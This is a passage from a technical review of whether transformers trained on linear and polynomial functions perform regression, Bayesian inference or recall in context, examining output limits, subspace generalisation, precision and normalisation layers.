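Naim and colleagues propose that, instead of performing regression, a network predicts by projecting from similar sequences, or parts of sequences, that it stored during training. They base this proposal on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came after it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022 and found them only in networks with two or more layers. Naim and colleagues' attention-only networks also needed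 two layers to work well.

The need for two layers does not favour this hypothesis over regression, because the two-layer network of von Oswald and colleagues also seemed to use its first layer to copy outputs before it could fit the function.

The hypothesis explains the boundary values better, since a network that builds its answers from stored sequences might produce no output larger than the values in them. The slope of 9 is again harder to explain. No training sequence resembles the prompt (1, 9), (2, 18), (3, ?) point by point, because no training line passes through (2, 18). The network would have to recognise the prompt as an enlarged version of a familiar one, such as (1, 4.5), (2, 9), (3, 13.5), and enlarge the answer to match. That would be scale equivariance over a limited range, one of the properties that distinguish regression from recall. The hypothesis can explain these results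 only if it includes a rule for combining or rescaling stored sequences, and such a rule could be hard to distinguish from approximate regression.

### Wider training and lower precision

If a network's limits come from its training distribution, training on a wider distribution should move them outwards. Naim and Asher tested this by training 12-layer networks with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly from [−a, a], for a = 1, 5, 10 and 100. The table gives the networks' mean squared errors for test inputs in [−1, 1] and coefficients in [−σ, σ], with the 2026 figures for a = 1.

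| Training width | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,318 | 2,093 |
| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 11.1 | 21.8 | 44.4 |

Wider training extends the useful range but reduces precision. At σ = 10, increasing the training width from 1 to 10 cuts the error from 27 to 0.49. At σ = 1, the same change raises the error from almost nothing to 0.13, more than a quarter of the zero score. The 2025 paper's heatmaps of error by input and coefficient, made for two of the models, show a similar disparity between networks. Least squares has no such trade-off, because it applies the same formula at every scale.

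At width 100 the network is useless on all these functions, with a typical error of about 47 when no correct answer exceeds 20. In 2025, Naim and Asher listed very wide training distributions among the conditions under which all their models failed. In the 2026 revision, written with Bolte, they no longer take this failure as evidence of an architectural limitation, because this setting also greatly increases the size and variance of the outputs. They conclude only that training on a wider distribution can delay the loss of accuracy but does not remove it.

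The caution is justified, because a typical training output at width 100 is about 3,300, and a miss of 47 is only 1.4% of that. The figure is 1.1% for widths 5 and 10, and 0.5% for width 1. Relative to the outputs they were trained on, the three wider networks are about equally precise. Predictions for small functions are poor because the training loss measures absolute squared error. An error of 47 adds the same amount to the loss whether a function's outputs are below 20 or reach 10,000.

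The results for width 5 are harder to explain. With inputs between −1 and 1 and coefficients up to 10, no output exceeds 20, well within that network's limit of 30. If the limit were the only problem, the error would stay near 0.03, but it rises to 1.61 at σ = 10. A predictor whose coefficients could not exceed 5 would have an error of at least 5.6, so the network again does better than it could if it kept to its prior. But its accuracy evidently depends on more than the size of the output. It may also depend on how inputs and outputs combine, since an output of 9 at x = 0.1, for example, could not occur in training.

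Naim and Asher suggest that accuracy depends on the proportion of training points that fall within the test range, not on how many do. To separate the two, they trained one network at width 1 for 100,000 steps and another at width 5 for 500,000, so that both received about the same number of inputs between −1 and 1. They report that the results were similar to earlier ones, and conclude that the number of such inputs is not the critical factor.

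This comparison equalises single inputs but not whole prompts. In the first network's training, every prompt has all its inputs between −1 and 1. For the second network, the chance that all 41 inputs fall in that interval is 1 in 5⁴¹, so its training almost certainly included no such prompt. These prompts are even rarer at width 100, where only one prompt in a million has even its first three inputs between −1 and 1. The test functions lie inside the wider networks' training range, but their training included practically no prompts like those in the test.

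## Changing the function class and the structure of the prompt

Researchers have also trained transformers on nonlinear functions and changed the order, range and layout of the examples. A method for fitting lines should respond predictably to such changes. For example, it should return the best-fitting line even when no line fits the examples exactly, and its answer should not depend on their order.

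### Sparse functions, small networks and decision trees

Garg and colleagues trained transformers on three more classes of functions with 20 inputs: linear functions with only 3 nonzero coefficients, neural networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, and decision trees of depth 4. (A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and returns the value stored at the end of the path.)

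The standard method for sparse linear functions is the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty λ Σⱼ |wⱼ| that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The transformer did better than least squares and about as well as the lasso, so the training data affected which method it learned. Exact Bayesian inference would do better still, because after four noiseless examples only the right one of the 1,140 ways to choose 3 coefficients out of 20 still fits. The lasso typically needs more examples than that. So the network seems to have used its prior only in part, like the network that Panwar and colleagues trained on coefficients of +1 and −1.

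On small neural networks, the transformer was about as accurate as a network of the same design trained by gradient descent on the prompt's examples. It could also learn linear functions in context. It learned unseen decision trees from 100 examples, which the standard greedy and boosting algorithms could not do. The decision tree result fits the Bayesian account better than the idea that transformers copy textbook algorithms, because a network can learn from training how the researchers generated the trees, and the textbook algorithms do not use this information. As with linear functions, tests on the training distribution cannot reveal a bounded range of outputs.

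### Choosing between function classes

Bai, Chen and colleagues proved in 2023 that a single transformer can contain several algorithms and choose between them for each prompt. In one construction, the network sets some of the examples aside, runs ridge regression with several penalties on the rest, and predicts with the fit that has the lowest error on the examples it set aside. In another, it first checks a simple property of the prompt, such as whether every output is 0 or 1, and then chooses between regression and classification. The constructions use simplified attention without softmax, and they don't show that a transformer would learn these algorithms in training.

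Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested transformers trained on mixtures of function classes. They used the 12-layer architecture of 2022 but trained on about a billion prompts. In one mixture, half the prompts came from dense linear functions of 20 inputs and half from linear functions with only 2 nonzero coefficients. They scaled the functions so that both classes had outputs of similar size.

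With 16 examples, the network trained on the mixture was about as accurate on each class as a network trained on that class alone. Other mixing proportions, and a mixture of linear functions and small neural networks, gave similar results. The extra error from uncertainty about the class was small and shrank quickly with more examples. But a network trained only on sparse linear functions did poorly on dense ones, and vice versa, so networks don't all learn the same linear regression rule regardless of their training data.

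The good performance on mixtures does not show that the network runs separate algorithms and picks one. The Bayes predictor for a mixture also adapts to the class, because it answers with

ŷ = Σ_c p_c m_c, with p_c proportional to π_c L_c.

Here m_c is the best prediction for class c, π_c is that class's share of the training prompts, and L_c is the probability density of the observed outputs under that class. As examples accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to one class.

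Yadlowsky and colleagues also varied the number of nonzero coefficients in the test functions. With very few or very many, the network's predictions were almost identical to those of the corresponding single-class network. With about 4, they lay between those of the two single-class networks. Exact inference would put all the weight on the dense class in that case, because no function with 2 nonzero coefficients fits 16 noiseless examples of a function with 4. The network behaved more like a Bayes predictor that allows for some noise, or like a selection procedure that blends its candidates.

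### Functions outside the mixture

To test how networks handle functions of a new form, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained networks with one input on lines, on cosine waves, or on both. The network trained on both could fit either kind. When they gave that network weighted sums of a line and a cosine, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated the sum but erratic if both contributed substantially.

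This failure rules out one natural kind of regression, which fits a weighted sum of basic functions that include x and cosines of many frequencies. A network that had learned to do this could fit the sum of a line and a cosine, because enough examples would determine the weights. The Bayes formula with a small amount of noise would not give erratic answers either, because its predictions would follow the lines or cosines that fit best.

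The network trained only on lines responded more regularly to the same prompts, approximately returning the line of best fit even though no line fitted the examples exactly. A regression algorithm would do this, as would the Bayes predictor if it assumed a little noise, but a stored range of outputs would not determine which line to choose.

In another test, the researchers changed the frequency of the cosines. The training functions were β cos(2πωx), with β drawn from a standard normal distribution and an average frequency ω of 1. At most about 100 of the billion training prompts had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. The networks coped with fairly rare frequencies but failed on extremely rare ones. Raising a cosine's frequency does not make its outputs larger, so an output limit cannot explain this failure. The networks could have failed because they had too few training prompts at these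 frequencies, but fast oscillations may also be harder to identify from a limited number of examples.

### Polynomials of degree 1 to 6

In *Analyzing limits for in-context learning*, Naim and Asher (2025) extended the work on lines to polynomials c₀ + c₁x + … + cₙxⁿ of degrees 1 to 6. They trained a 12-layer network for each degree, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested it on polynomials with coefficients between −σ and σ. A polynomial of degree n has n + 1 coefficients, so they left the first n + 1 predictions out of the error.

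In Naim and Asher's 2026 revision, written with Bolte, the mean squared error at σ = 10 is 27.1 for degree 1 and 37.7 for degree 6. Always answering zero would give expected errors of 44.4 and 65.2, so the two networks' errors are about 61% and 58% as large.

Naim, Bolte and Asher, in their workshop paper *Analyzing limits for in-context learning*, treat this similarity as evidence that the networks are not performing regression. They argue that a network running a regression algorithm should not have similar errors on all degrees, because higher degrees are harder to compute. They add that regression algorithms are robust to changes in the test distribution, while the networks are not.

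The argument from similarity is weak because polynomial regression is ordinary linear regression with the powers 1, x, x², …, xⁿ as inputs. Only the list of inputs gets longer with the degree. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, construct a transformer that works this way. Its early layers multiply entries to form the powers, and a final layer of linear attention predicts

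ŷ = ((1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ v(xᵢ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ v(x′),

where n is now the number of examples, v(x) is the list of powers, and Σ is the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ over the input distribution. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the degree, so a deep network could run the same algorithm for degree 1 and degree 6. Hsu and colleagues also trained transformers on polynomials of degree 4, and a softmax version was about as accurate as one built to match the construction. Because they trained and tested on the same distribution, this does not show that the softmax version had learned the construction.

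The errors also differ within the training range. At σ = 1, the error is 0.000009 for degree 1 and 0.00091 for degree 6, a hundredfold increase. The 2025 tables show both as 0.0 because of rounding. An approximate regression algorithm should lose accuracy in this way because high powers of x resemble one another on [−1, 1]. The largest eigenvalue of Σ is 3 times the smallest for degree 1 and about 10,000 times the smallest for degree 6, so small errors in the calculation have much larger effects for degree 6. But a polynomial with seven coefficients is also harder to predict by other methods, so the increase does not establish that the networks use regression.

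An output limit shared by all the networks would also produce similar errors outside the training range. The table compares the measured errors at σ = 10 with those of ideal predictors that are exact up to a limit and constant beyond it.

| Predictor | Degree 1 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 27.1 | 37.7 |
| Exact, with outputs limited to ±2 | 26 | 43 |
| Exact, with outputs limited to the training extremes | 26 | 14 |
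| Always answering zero | 44 | 65 |

An ideal predictor with the same output limit of 2 in both cases roughly reproduces both errors, even though it fits every polynomial exactly below that limit. Similar errors therefore do not rule out regression with a bounded output.

The comparison also counts against the conjecture that networks store their extreme training outputs. These extremes are ±2 for degree 1 and ±7 for degree 6, so if they were the limits on the networks' outputs, the degree-6 network should have had the lower error. Instead, its error was more than twice the predicted 14. Either its limit is well below 7, or it makes large errors before reaching the limit. This may be partly because outputs near 7 are rare, since they require the input and all seven coefficients to be near their extremes.

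Naim and Asher also report that a network trained on cubics could approximate eˣ, sin x and ln(1 + x) between 0 and 1. These functions are close to cubics, and the first terms of their Taylor series have coefficients between −1 and 1. The result therefore agrees with Yadlowsky and colleagues' finding that networks handle new functions when they are close to the training functions.

### Leaving out some degrees

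In 2025, Naim and Asher also trained a network on polynomials of degrees 1, 3 and 5 and tested it on degrees 2 and 4. At σ = 5, its error on quadratics was 3.3, compared with 4.0 for a network trained only on quadratics. A version without feed-forward layers had an error of 2.3. They suggested that gaps in the training data may lead a network to learn structure common to all polynomials.

However, a quadratic is a cubic whose leading coefficient is zero, and the training data contained cubics with leading coefficients arbitrarily close to zero. Least squares with powers up to x⁵ fits quadratics exactly, and so would the Bayes formula for cubics if the quadratic's coefficients are within the training range. The experiment therefore shows that the network did not need examples labelled by degree, but it does not show whether the network was doing regression or Bayesian inference.

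In an early version of the paper, Naim and Asher also suggested that polynomials of higher degree help because they produce a wider range of outputs. The wider range probably does help, but it is not a full explanation. Polynomials of degree 5 have outputs up to 6 in training. If the network could fit lines exactly up to that limit, its error on lines at σ = 5 would be about 0.1, but it was 2.6.

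The 2026 revision adds schedules with larger gaps, such as degrees 1 and 9, and acknowledges that training the networks on one degree at a time was a flaw in the design. Each stage lasted about 167,000 steps in the schedule with degrees 1, 3 and 5, and 250,000 in the one with degrees 1 and 9. A network can forget earlier degrees while it trains on later ones, so poor results on a degree may reflect forgetting rather than an inability to fill the gap. The researchers say that separating these explanations would require mixing the degrees throughout training. They conclude only that schedules of this kind do not solve the generalisation problem.

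### Training on the parts of a line

Every line is the sum of a constant and a multiple of x. In the workshop paper, Naim and colleagues tested whether a network could learn these two parts separately and then combine them. They trained one network on constants and on lines through the origin, and another on lines of the form a(cos θᵢ + x sin θᵢ) for several angles. The second network did better than the first, but neither did as well as a network trained in the ordinary way. The researchers conclude that small transformers do not capture the structure of the class.

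The best predictor for such training data fits either a constant or a line through the origin, allowing for a trace of noise. Given the examples (0, 0.5) and (1, 1), which lie on 0.5x + 0.5, it predicts 0.75 for a query at −1, where the correct answer is 0. It uses the constant 0.75 because this has a squared error of 0.125 on the examples, compared with 0.25 for the best line through the origin. The training data contained nothing that would teach the network to add the two parts, so its failure to do so is compatible with Bayesian inference.

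If a network could learn only rules that are linear in the context outputs, such as a gradient step, its average error would depend on the coefficients only through their variances and covariance. Equal numbers of constants and lines through the origin give uncorrelated coefficients with equal variances, as ordinary training does, so the same rule would be best in both cases. The poorer result suggests that the network was not limited to such rules and learned one specific to the two parts, although forgetting could also explain it if the researchers trained on one part after the other. In either case, the result does not show which rule a network learns from complete lines.

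### Sorting and reversing the examples

Least squares gives the same answer whatever the order of the examples. Naim and colleagues tested the effect of order in 2024 by sorting the inputs from smallest to largest. For the 12-layer network trained on normally distributed coefficients, sorting raised the error from 3.1 to 3.7 at σ = 5 but lowered it from 74 to 59 at σ = 10. For a network trained on a mixture of two normal distributions, sorting lowered the error at σ = 10 from 30 to 21. Naim and colleagues write that the improvement occurs at small σ, but their table shows it mainly at large σ.

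These numbers do not show that the networks' predictions depend on order. The score averages predictions over nearly every position in the prompt, and sorting changes which examples come before each query. In a sorted prompt, every query is larger than all the inputs before it and usually close to the last one. An approximate algorithm that ignored order could therefore have a different average error on sorted prompts. A better test would shuffle a fixed set of examples and keep the query the same.

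A close example may help the networks at large σ, but they still do much worse than a simple average of the outputs of nearby examples. On prompts with standard normal inputs and σ = 10, averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples gives an error of 4.0, compared with 73.5 for the 12-layer network. Averaging is scale equivariant and has no fixed output limit, so it still works on large outputs where the network fails.

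An early version of the paper by Naim and Asher listed each output before its input and asked for the input at which the function is zero. They counted a function as solved if the model's answer was within 20% of the true zero on at least 70% of 64 prompts. The network trained on polynomials of degrees 1, 3 and 5 solved 139 of 200 functions, while GPT-4 solved 18. The trained network solved all 20 logarithmic functions but only 12 of 20 lines, and the version without feed-forward layers solved none of the lines.

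Lines should be among the easiest cases for least squares, since the inverse of a line is another line. The results are therefore evidence against a general regression rule. They don't rule out a regression rule with a limited range, or the Bayes predictor for bounded coefficients, because if a line's slope is between −1 and 1, the slope of its inverse is at least 1 in absolute value and can be far larger than anything in training.

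### Changing the range of the inputs

The 2026 revision includes a network trained on inputs between 0 and 1, with slopes and intercepts drawn from [−1, 0] and [1, 2]. The researchers intended to leave a gap in the values that training covered. When they tested 1.5x + 1.5 and gradually moved the inputs out of the training interval, the predictions failed abruptly.

Both coefficients of this test function are 1.5, which is inside the training range, so the experiment does not test the gap. The training outputs also have no gap, since they cover everything from −2 to 4. To test the gap, one could use 0.5x + 0.5 with inputs between 0 and 1. Least squares would fit it exactly, whereas the Bayes formula with a trace of noise would choose from the permitted lines. The experiment does show that predictions fail outside the training inputs. They began to fail before the correct outputs left the training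 range, since those outputs are about 1.5 just below x = 0 and about 3 just above x = 1.

The test mentioned earlier is a cleaner version. A network trained on inputs between 0 and 1 lost its accuracy between −1 and 0, although the inputs were no larger in magnitude. If the slopes are symmetric around zero, as in the standard setup, the outputs have the same distribution on both intervals, so an output limit cannot explain the loss. Least squares and the Bayes predictor for lines would both stay accurate between −1 and 0, so the network does not follow either of them there.

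A regression algorithm that stores information about its training inputs, however, would fail. The formula of Hsu and colleagues is an example, as is the layer that Zhang and colleagues proved linear attention learns. For lines with inputs uniform on [0, 1], the stored matrix is

Σ⁻¹ = [ 4 −6 ; −6 12 ].

With a long context of inputs between 0 and 1, this formula gives the correct line. With inputs between −1 and 0, it turns f(x) = x into 7x − 4, so at x = −0.5 it predicts −7.5 instead of −0.5. The trained network's failure is therefore evidence that it did not learn a method that works for any inputs, but it may still have learned regression tuned to the training inputs.

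Naim and colleagues interpret these failures as a sign that the network mainly recognises sequences similar to those in training. The errors could help to decide between this explanation and reliance on stored input statistics. If the network relies on stored statistics, its wrong predictions should still form a straight line when plotted against the query, and they should double when all the context outputs double. Recognition of familiar sequences gives no reason to expect either pattern.

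## Tests on input and weight directions absent from training (2025)

Tests in 2024 gave networks larger numbers than they had been trained on. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, instead changed the directions of the vectors and kept their usual size. They trained networks on inputs, or coefficient vectors, from half the dimensions of a 20-dimensional space and tested them on the other half. The networks failed, and the researchers concluded that transformers do not learn least squares in context.

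### Training on half of the directions

The network, the training schedule and the prompts of 40 noiseless examples followed Garg and colleagues. In the main experiment, the researchers chose a random 10-dimensional subspace, A, of the 20-dimensional input space and projected each training input onto it. They drew the coefficients from a standard normal distribution in all 20 dimensions. They then tested the network on inputs from A, from the whole space, and from B, the subspace of all directions at right angles to A. A two-dimensional equivalent of the test on B would be to train on inputs such as (2, 0) and test on inputs such as (0, 2).

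Least squares is indifferent to this change because it has no preferred directions. Suppose a rotation R carries A onto B. Applying it to every input in a prompt changes the least squares coefficients from ŵ to Rŵ and the query from x′ to Rx′, so the prediction stays the same:

(Rŵ)·(Rx′) = ŵ·x′.

For least squares, a prompt from B is therefore a prompt from A in different coordinates, and 10 examples determine the answer in both cases. Ridge regression and gradient descent from zero have the same symmetry. The outputs are equally large for A and B, so a limit on output size cannot explain a difference between them.

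The network did well on inputs from A but far worse on inputs from B. Hill and colleagues also mixed the two, multiplying each input's part in A by t and its part in B by 1 − t. The error grew gradually as t fell from 1 to 0.

The researchers tested whether the network does least squares on the part of each input that lies in A and ignores the rest. They projected the mixed inputs onto A, kept the true outputs and ran least squares. This baseline makes errors because the outputs also depend on the part removed by the projection. The network's errors differed from the baseline's, so it was not doing exact least squares on the familiar part alone. It could still have been doing an approximate regression that the unfamiliar part disturbs.

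In a second experiment, the inputs filled all 20 dimensions and the coefficients were confined to A. The results were nearly identical, and Hill and colleagues consider the analysis identical too. But a Bayes predictor would behave differently in the two experiments. When only the inputs are restricted, the prior covers every coefficient vector, so the Bayes predictor is least squares and should succeed on B. When the coefficients are restricted, the prior excludes those in B. If it allowed for a trace of noise, the Bayes predictor would then fit the outputs using only the part of each input in A. With 40 examples of a function from B, it would fit chance patterns, and its error would be about a third larger than that of always predicting zero.

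The networks used the restriction on their coefficients. In further runs with subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions, the error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the subspace, whereas least squares on all 20 coordinates needs 20 examples. So failure on excluded coefficients is evidence against a fixed least squares routine but is consistent with the Bayesian account. Failure on unfamiliar inputs is evidence against both as descriptions of what the network does on every prompt.

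### The precision gap on matched prompts

Hill and colleagues consider a second finding more fundamental. Even on prompts from the training distribution, the network's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares when there were more examples than dimensions. With fewer examples, all the methods performed similarly. Training the network for up to three times as long made no appreciable difference.

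The size of this gap depends heavily on the baseline. With noiseless data, least squares is accurate down to the computer's rounding error, so any approximate method will look far worse. Even ridge regression, which is a regression algorithm, was several orders of magnitude worse than least squares. The result therefore rules out that the transformer is an exact solver, as the small errors reported in 2022 already had, but it could still be an approximate one.

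*Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) had already compared transformers with gradient descent. The transformers' mean squared error stopped improving at about 10⁻⁵, even when the examples fully determined the coefficients, while gradient descent reached an error nine orders of magnitude lower. This comparison is more informative than one with an exact method, because gradient descent is also approximate and needs only enough steps to reach that precision.

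To look for the cause, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on basic operations. The models struggled to multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry with high precision. Regression depends on such products, and the GeLU constructions of 2022 also compute them only approximately.

Liu and colleagues trained a model to compute a single gradient update, rather than the answer in one pass, and then applied the model repeatedly. This method was two orders of magnitude more accurate than a transformer with the same number of parameters trained in the usual way. Repetition helps because each step can correct errors left by earlier ones, whereas a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers.

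Later work has not closed the gap for ordinary transformers. The transformer in *Algebraformer* (2025), built to solve systems of linear equations, reached a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴. Newton's method still converged when it used these inexact solutions as steps. *Ordinary Least Squares is a Special Case of Transformer* (2026) reports that, after training, a constrained linear-attention model's predictions matched the least squares solution almost exactly. However, the model appears to store the inverse covariance of the inputs in its weights, so it would fail when the covariance changes, as the linear layer of Zhang and colleagues does.

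### A pattern in the last layer on familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues also looked for signs inside the network that a prompt was unfamiliar. For each of the 41 inputs in a prompt, they took the network's internal vector just before the readout. They applied a singular value decomposition to these vectors to find the few directions that account for most of their size. On familiar prompts, two directions dominated, and this pair, which the researchers call a spectral signature, was almost the same for every prompt. On unfamiliar prompts, the vectors spread over more directions, and these changed from prompt to prompt.

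To measure it, they computed reference directions from 20 pooled prompts and recorded how closely each new prompt's top two directions matched them, giving two numbers per prompt. They fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to the numbers from familiar prompts and marked the region that should contain 95% of them. The table shows how many new prompts fell inside that region.

| Inputs used in training | Test prompts from A | Test prompts from B |
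|---|---|---|
| Only A | 94% | 19% |
| All 20 dimensions | 91% | 93% |

The second network was trained on both subspaces, and its signature appeared on both. The pattern therefore depends on the training data rather than on any special property of B.

The two directions also account for most of the prediction. When the researchers removed everything else from the final vectors, the first network's predictions changed by a mean squared difference of 0.195, or about 2% of the mean squared output. That difference is still more than ten times the squared error of about 0.01 that the 2022 network reached with 40 examples, so some of the fine detail needed for an accurate prediction seems to lie outside the two directions.

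Prompts with a stronger signature had lower errors, but this evidence is correlational. The comparison pooled prompts from A and B, which differ in both signature and error, so the correlation would appear even if signature strength and error were unrelated within each group. The researchers did not restore the usual directions on an unfamiliar prompt to see whether its error fell. The disordered vectors could simply result from mistakes in earlier layers.

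The signature also does not identify the rule that the network uses, because many kinds of predictor could produce it. A network that outputs a single number needs one direction to carry that number. The second direction could be the average of the internal vectors, since the published procedure does not mention subtracting it.

### When training on part of the coefficient space is enough

In other experiments from 2025, networks generalised well beyond their training functions. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Chase Goddard and colleagues used functions of 10 inputs whose coefficient vectors had length 1, so each function corresponded to a point on a sphere. They drew the training functions from within an angle φ of a fixed direction, and trained 12 networks with φ from 15° to 180°. Each prompt had 50 examples.

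When φ was below about 120°, the networks had low error only on the part of the sphere covered in training. Above 120°, they had low error everywhere, including almost directly opposite the centre of the training region. With noise of variance 0.25 in the outputs, the threshold rose to about 135°. The threshold did not change with network depth, and it was still about 120° with only 3 inputs.

A 120° region covers about 94% of the sphere's surface in 10 dimensions and 75% in 3 dimensions. A 105° region, which is not enough, covers about 78% in 10 dimensions. The angle therefore describes the threshold better than the share of functions seen in training does.

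The functions left out are still a demanding test, because a target 175° from the centre is 55° from the nearest training function. Choosing that nearest function, which is about the best the Bayes formula can do, would give a squared error of about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero. The networks above the threshold did much better, so they were not following the Bayes predictor for their training distribution. They behaved much like least squares, except that their error did not fall to zero after 10 examples.

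The networks trained with φ of at least 45° also handled coefficient vectors shorter than any in training. This agrees with the earlier coefficient-scale tests, in which networks failed on functions that were too large.

Goddard and colleagues suggest that the networks of Hill and colleagues failed because the coefficient vectors of the test functions were orthogonal to those of the training functions. The experiments do differ in this respect. Even a narrow region of the sphere contains some variation in all 10 dimensions, whereas A contains none in the directions of B.

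Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, analysed this difference mathematically. They took two 5-dimensional subspaces at right angles in a 20-dimensional space and trained one model on coefficients from the first subspace only. For a second model, each training function's coefficients came from one subspace or the other, never a combination of the two. The test coefficients came from a subspace between them, at an angle θ to the first.

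For a single layer of linear attention trained on one subspace, they proved that the error on long prompts approaches

r sin²θ + s²,

where r is the dimension of the subspace and s² is the noise variance. With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 1.25 at 30°, 2.5 at 45° and 5 at 90°, which is the same as always answering zero. The layer takes one gradient step and projects the result onto the training subspace, which discards everything outside it. After training on both subspaces, the layer keeps both parts, and its error approaches the noise level at every angle.

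In the second case, a linear layer can store only one matrix for all functions, so the experiments with a 6-layer GPT-2-style network are more informative. That network's error also approached zero at every angle. If it had learned to identify the subspace and then fit a function within it, it would have failed on functions that combine the two subspaces. After training on one subspace, its error matched the formula.

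This failure also departs from exact Bayesian inference. To avoid a technical problem, Kwon and colleagues gave the coefficients a variance of at least 0.00001 in every direction, so no direction was absent. With noiseless data, the exact Bayes predictor would recover any coefficient vector after 20 examples. But ignoring the 15 weak directions adds only 0.00015 to the expected squared error, far less than the usual error of such networks, so learning them would barely have reduced the training loss.

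Kwon and colleagues propose that networks generalise to any function that is a linear combination of training functions. A network they trained on multiples of three fixed cosine waves, one wave at a time, also generalised to mixtures of the waves. But this condition is not always sufficient. Every function on Goddard's sphere is a linear combination of functions in a 90° region of it, yet networks trained on that region failed outside it. Yadlowsky and colleagues' network also gave erratic answers for sums of a line and a cosine, but the cosines in its training data varied in frequency, so its task was more than linear regression on a few fixed functions.

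### Directions that receive no training signal

There is a general objection to drawing strong conclusions from failures on B. The network first multiplies each input by an embedding matrix E. If every training input lies in A, the part of E that acts on B never affects the training loss, so training cannot determine what that part should be. A network could therefore learn to fit functions perfectly from inputs in A and still fail on B because E does not encode those inputs properly.

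Given enough noiseless examples, an exact least squares routine would make the same predictions even if all the inputs were distorted by the same invertible linear map. But training adjusts the weights in a transformer's later layers only for the internal vectors that arise during training. A 256-dimensional embedding leaves plenty of room for inputs from B to end up in directions that those layers never processed during training.

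The training schedule weakens the objection slightly. Hill and colleagues kept the 2022 curriculum, which sets some input coordinates to zero during the first 30,000 steps. If they zeroed the coordinates after the projection, as their description suggests, those early inputs had components in B. The network then trained for 470,000 steps without such inputs, so it may have lost whatever it had learned about them.

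The objection does not apply in the same way to restricted coefficients. There the inputs fill all 20 dimensions, so training does adjust the weights that read B. The network fails on new functions because it has learned from the data that this part of the input has no effect on the output.

Both failures are compatible with regression within the training subspace. The single layer analysed by Kwon and colleagues provably takes a gradient step, yet it fails completely on coefficients at right angles to those in training. The experiments do rule out any method that treats all directions alike, as ordinary least squares does.

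Softmax attention can leave a direction untrained even when the training inputs span it. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a single softmax layer whose inputs come from a fixed set of K perpendicular unit vectors. The layer only needs to find the example whose input matches the query and copy its output. If the test inputs are perpendicular to all the training inputs, every example gets equal attention and the layer returns the average output. When K is large, this is almost as bad as always returning zero.

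With K = 2, suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the test inputs are the same pair rotated by 45°, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the test inputs have outputs 4 and 0 and the query is the first input, the layer returns 2 instead of 4. The direction (0.71, 0.71) is the average of the training inputs, scaled to length one. Any weight the layer places on it adds the same amount to every training score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The training loss therefore does not depend on that weight, even though the training inputs span the whole plane. The theorem concerns copying by a single layer, so it does not predict the size of the errors in deep regression networks, but it shows that the span of the training inputs does not determine what softmax attention learns.

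If untrained directions are the problem, varying the subspace between prompts should help. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025), Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues trained linear-attention networks on prompts whose 18-dimensional inputs lay in a 10-dimensional subspace, apart from noise in half of them. Unlike A, this subspace changed with every prompt. The learned attention matrices were close to multiples of the identity on the input coordinates, so they treated every input direction alike. The resulting rule generalises GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues had identified.

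A follow-up, *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026), used softmax attention and removed all fixed directions from the network. Each layer applies a new random rotation to the inputs before attention and reverses it afterwards. The networks learned from prompts with 15 noiseless examples, each with 15 inputs. Replacing the learned matrices in each layer with two numbers still reproduced the predictions closely (R² above 0.98).

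Each layer in this simplified version multiplies the inputs and outputs by the same matrix C, so X becomes CX and y becomes Cy. If y = Xw before the layer, the same w still fits afterwards, whatever its size or direction. The layers gradually make the equations easier to solve. The median condition number of XXᵀ, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer.

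The random rotations prevent such a network from systematically favouring A over B. Ordinary transformers do not have this symmetry built in, so they have to learn from training data that all directions are equivalent, and inputs confined to one fixed subspace provide no evidence of this.

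## What causes the limit, and whether removing it restores regression (2026)

Researchers have tried to remove the limit on outputs by deleting or replacing one component of the network and retraining it. Random rotations similarly change the architecture, so that the network cannot favour some input directions over others. Most of the experiments on the limit are in a 2026 revision by Naim, Asher and Jérôme Bolte, the fourth version of a paper that first appeared in February 2025. The paper's explanation of the limit changed twice between the first version and the fourth.

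The first version attributed the limit to attention. The researchers had removed the feed-forward layers, then layer normalisation, then the residual connections, and reported that predictions still levelled off after each removal. The later workshop paper by Naim, Asher and Bolte reported instead that networks retrained without layer normalisation gave much larger outputs and had no fixed limit. It attributed the limits to layer normalisation but still placed them at the largest and smallest training outputs. The 2026 revision proves that the final normalisation makes some limit unavoidable, but reports that networks without this layer still fail on large outputs.

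Unless stated otherwise, the networks below have 12 layers and 8 heads. They were trained on lines with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, and tested on lines with the same input range but coefficients between −σ and σ.

### A limit that follows from the architecture

The proof takes a few lines. Let z be the last vector of the residual stream at the query, with d entries, mean μ and variance ν. The final normalisation turns it into

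h = γ ⊙ t + β, with t = (z − μ) / √(ν + ε),

where γ and β are the learned scale and shift, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The squared length of t is dν/(ν + ε), which is less than d. If g is the largest entry of γ in absolute value, h has length at most g√d + ‖β‖. For a linear readout ŷ = u·h + c, it follows that

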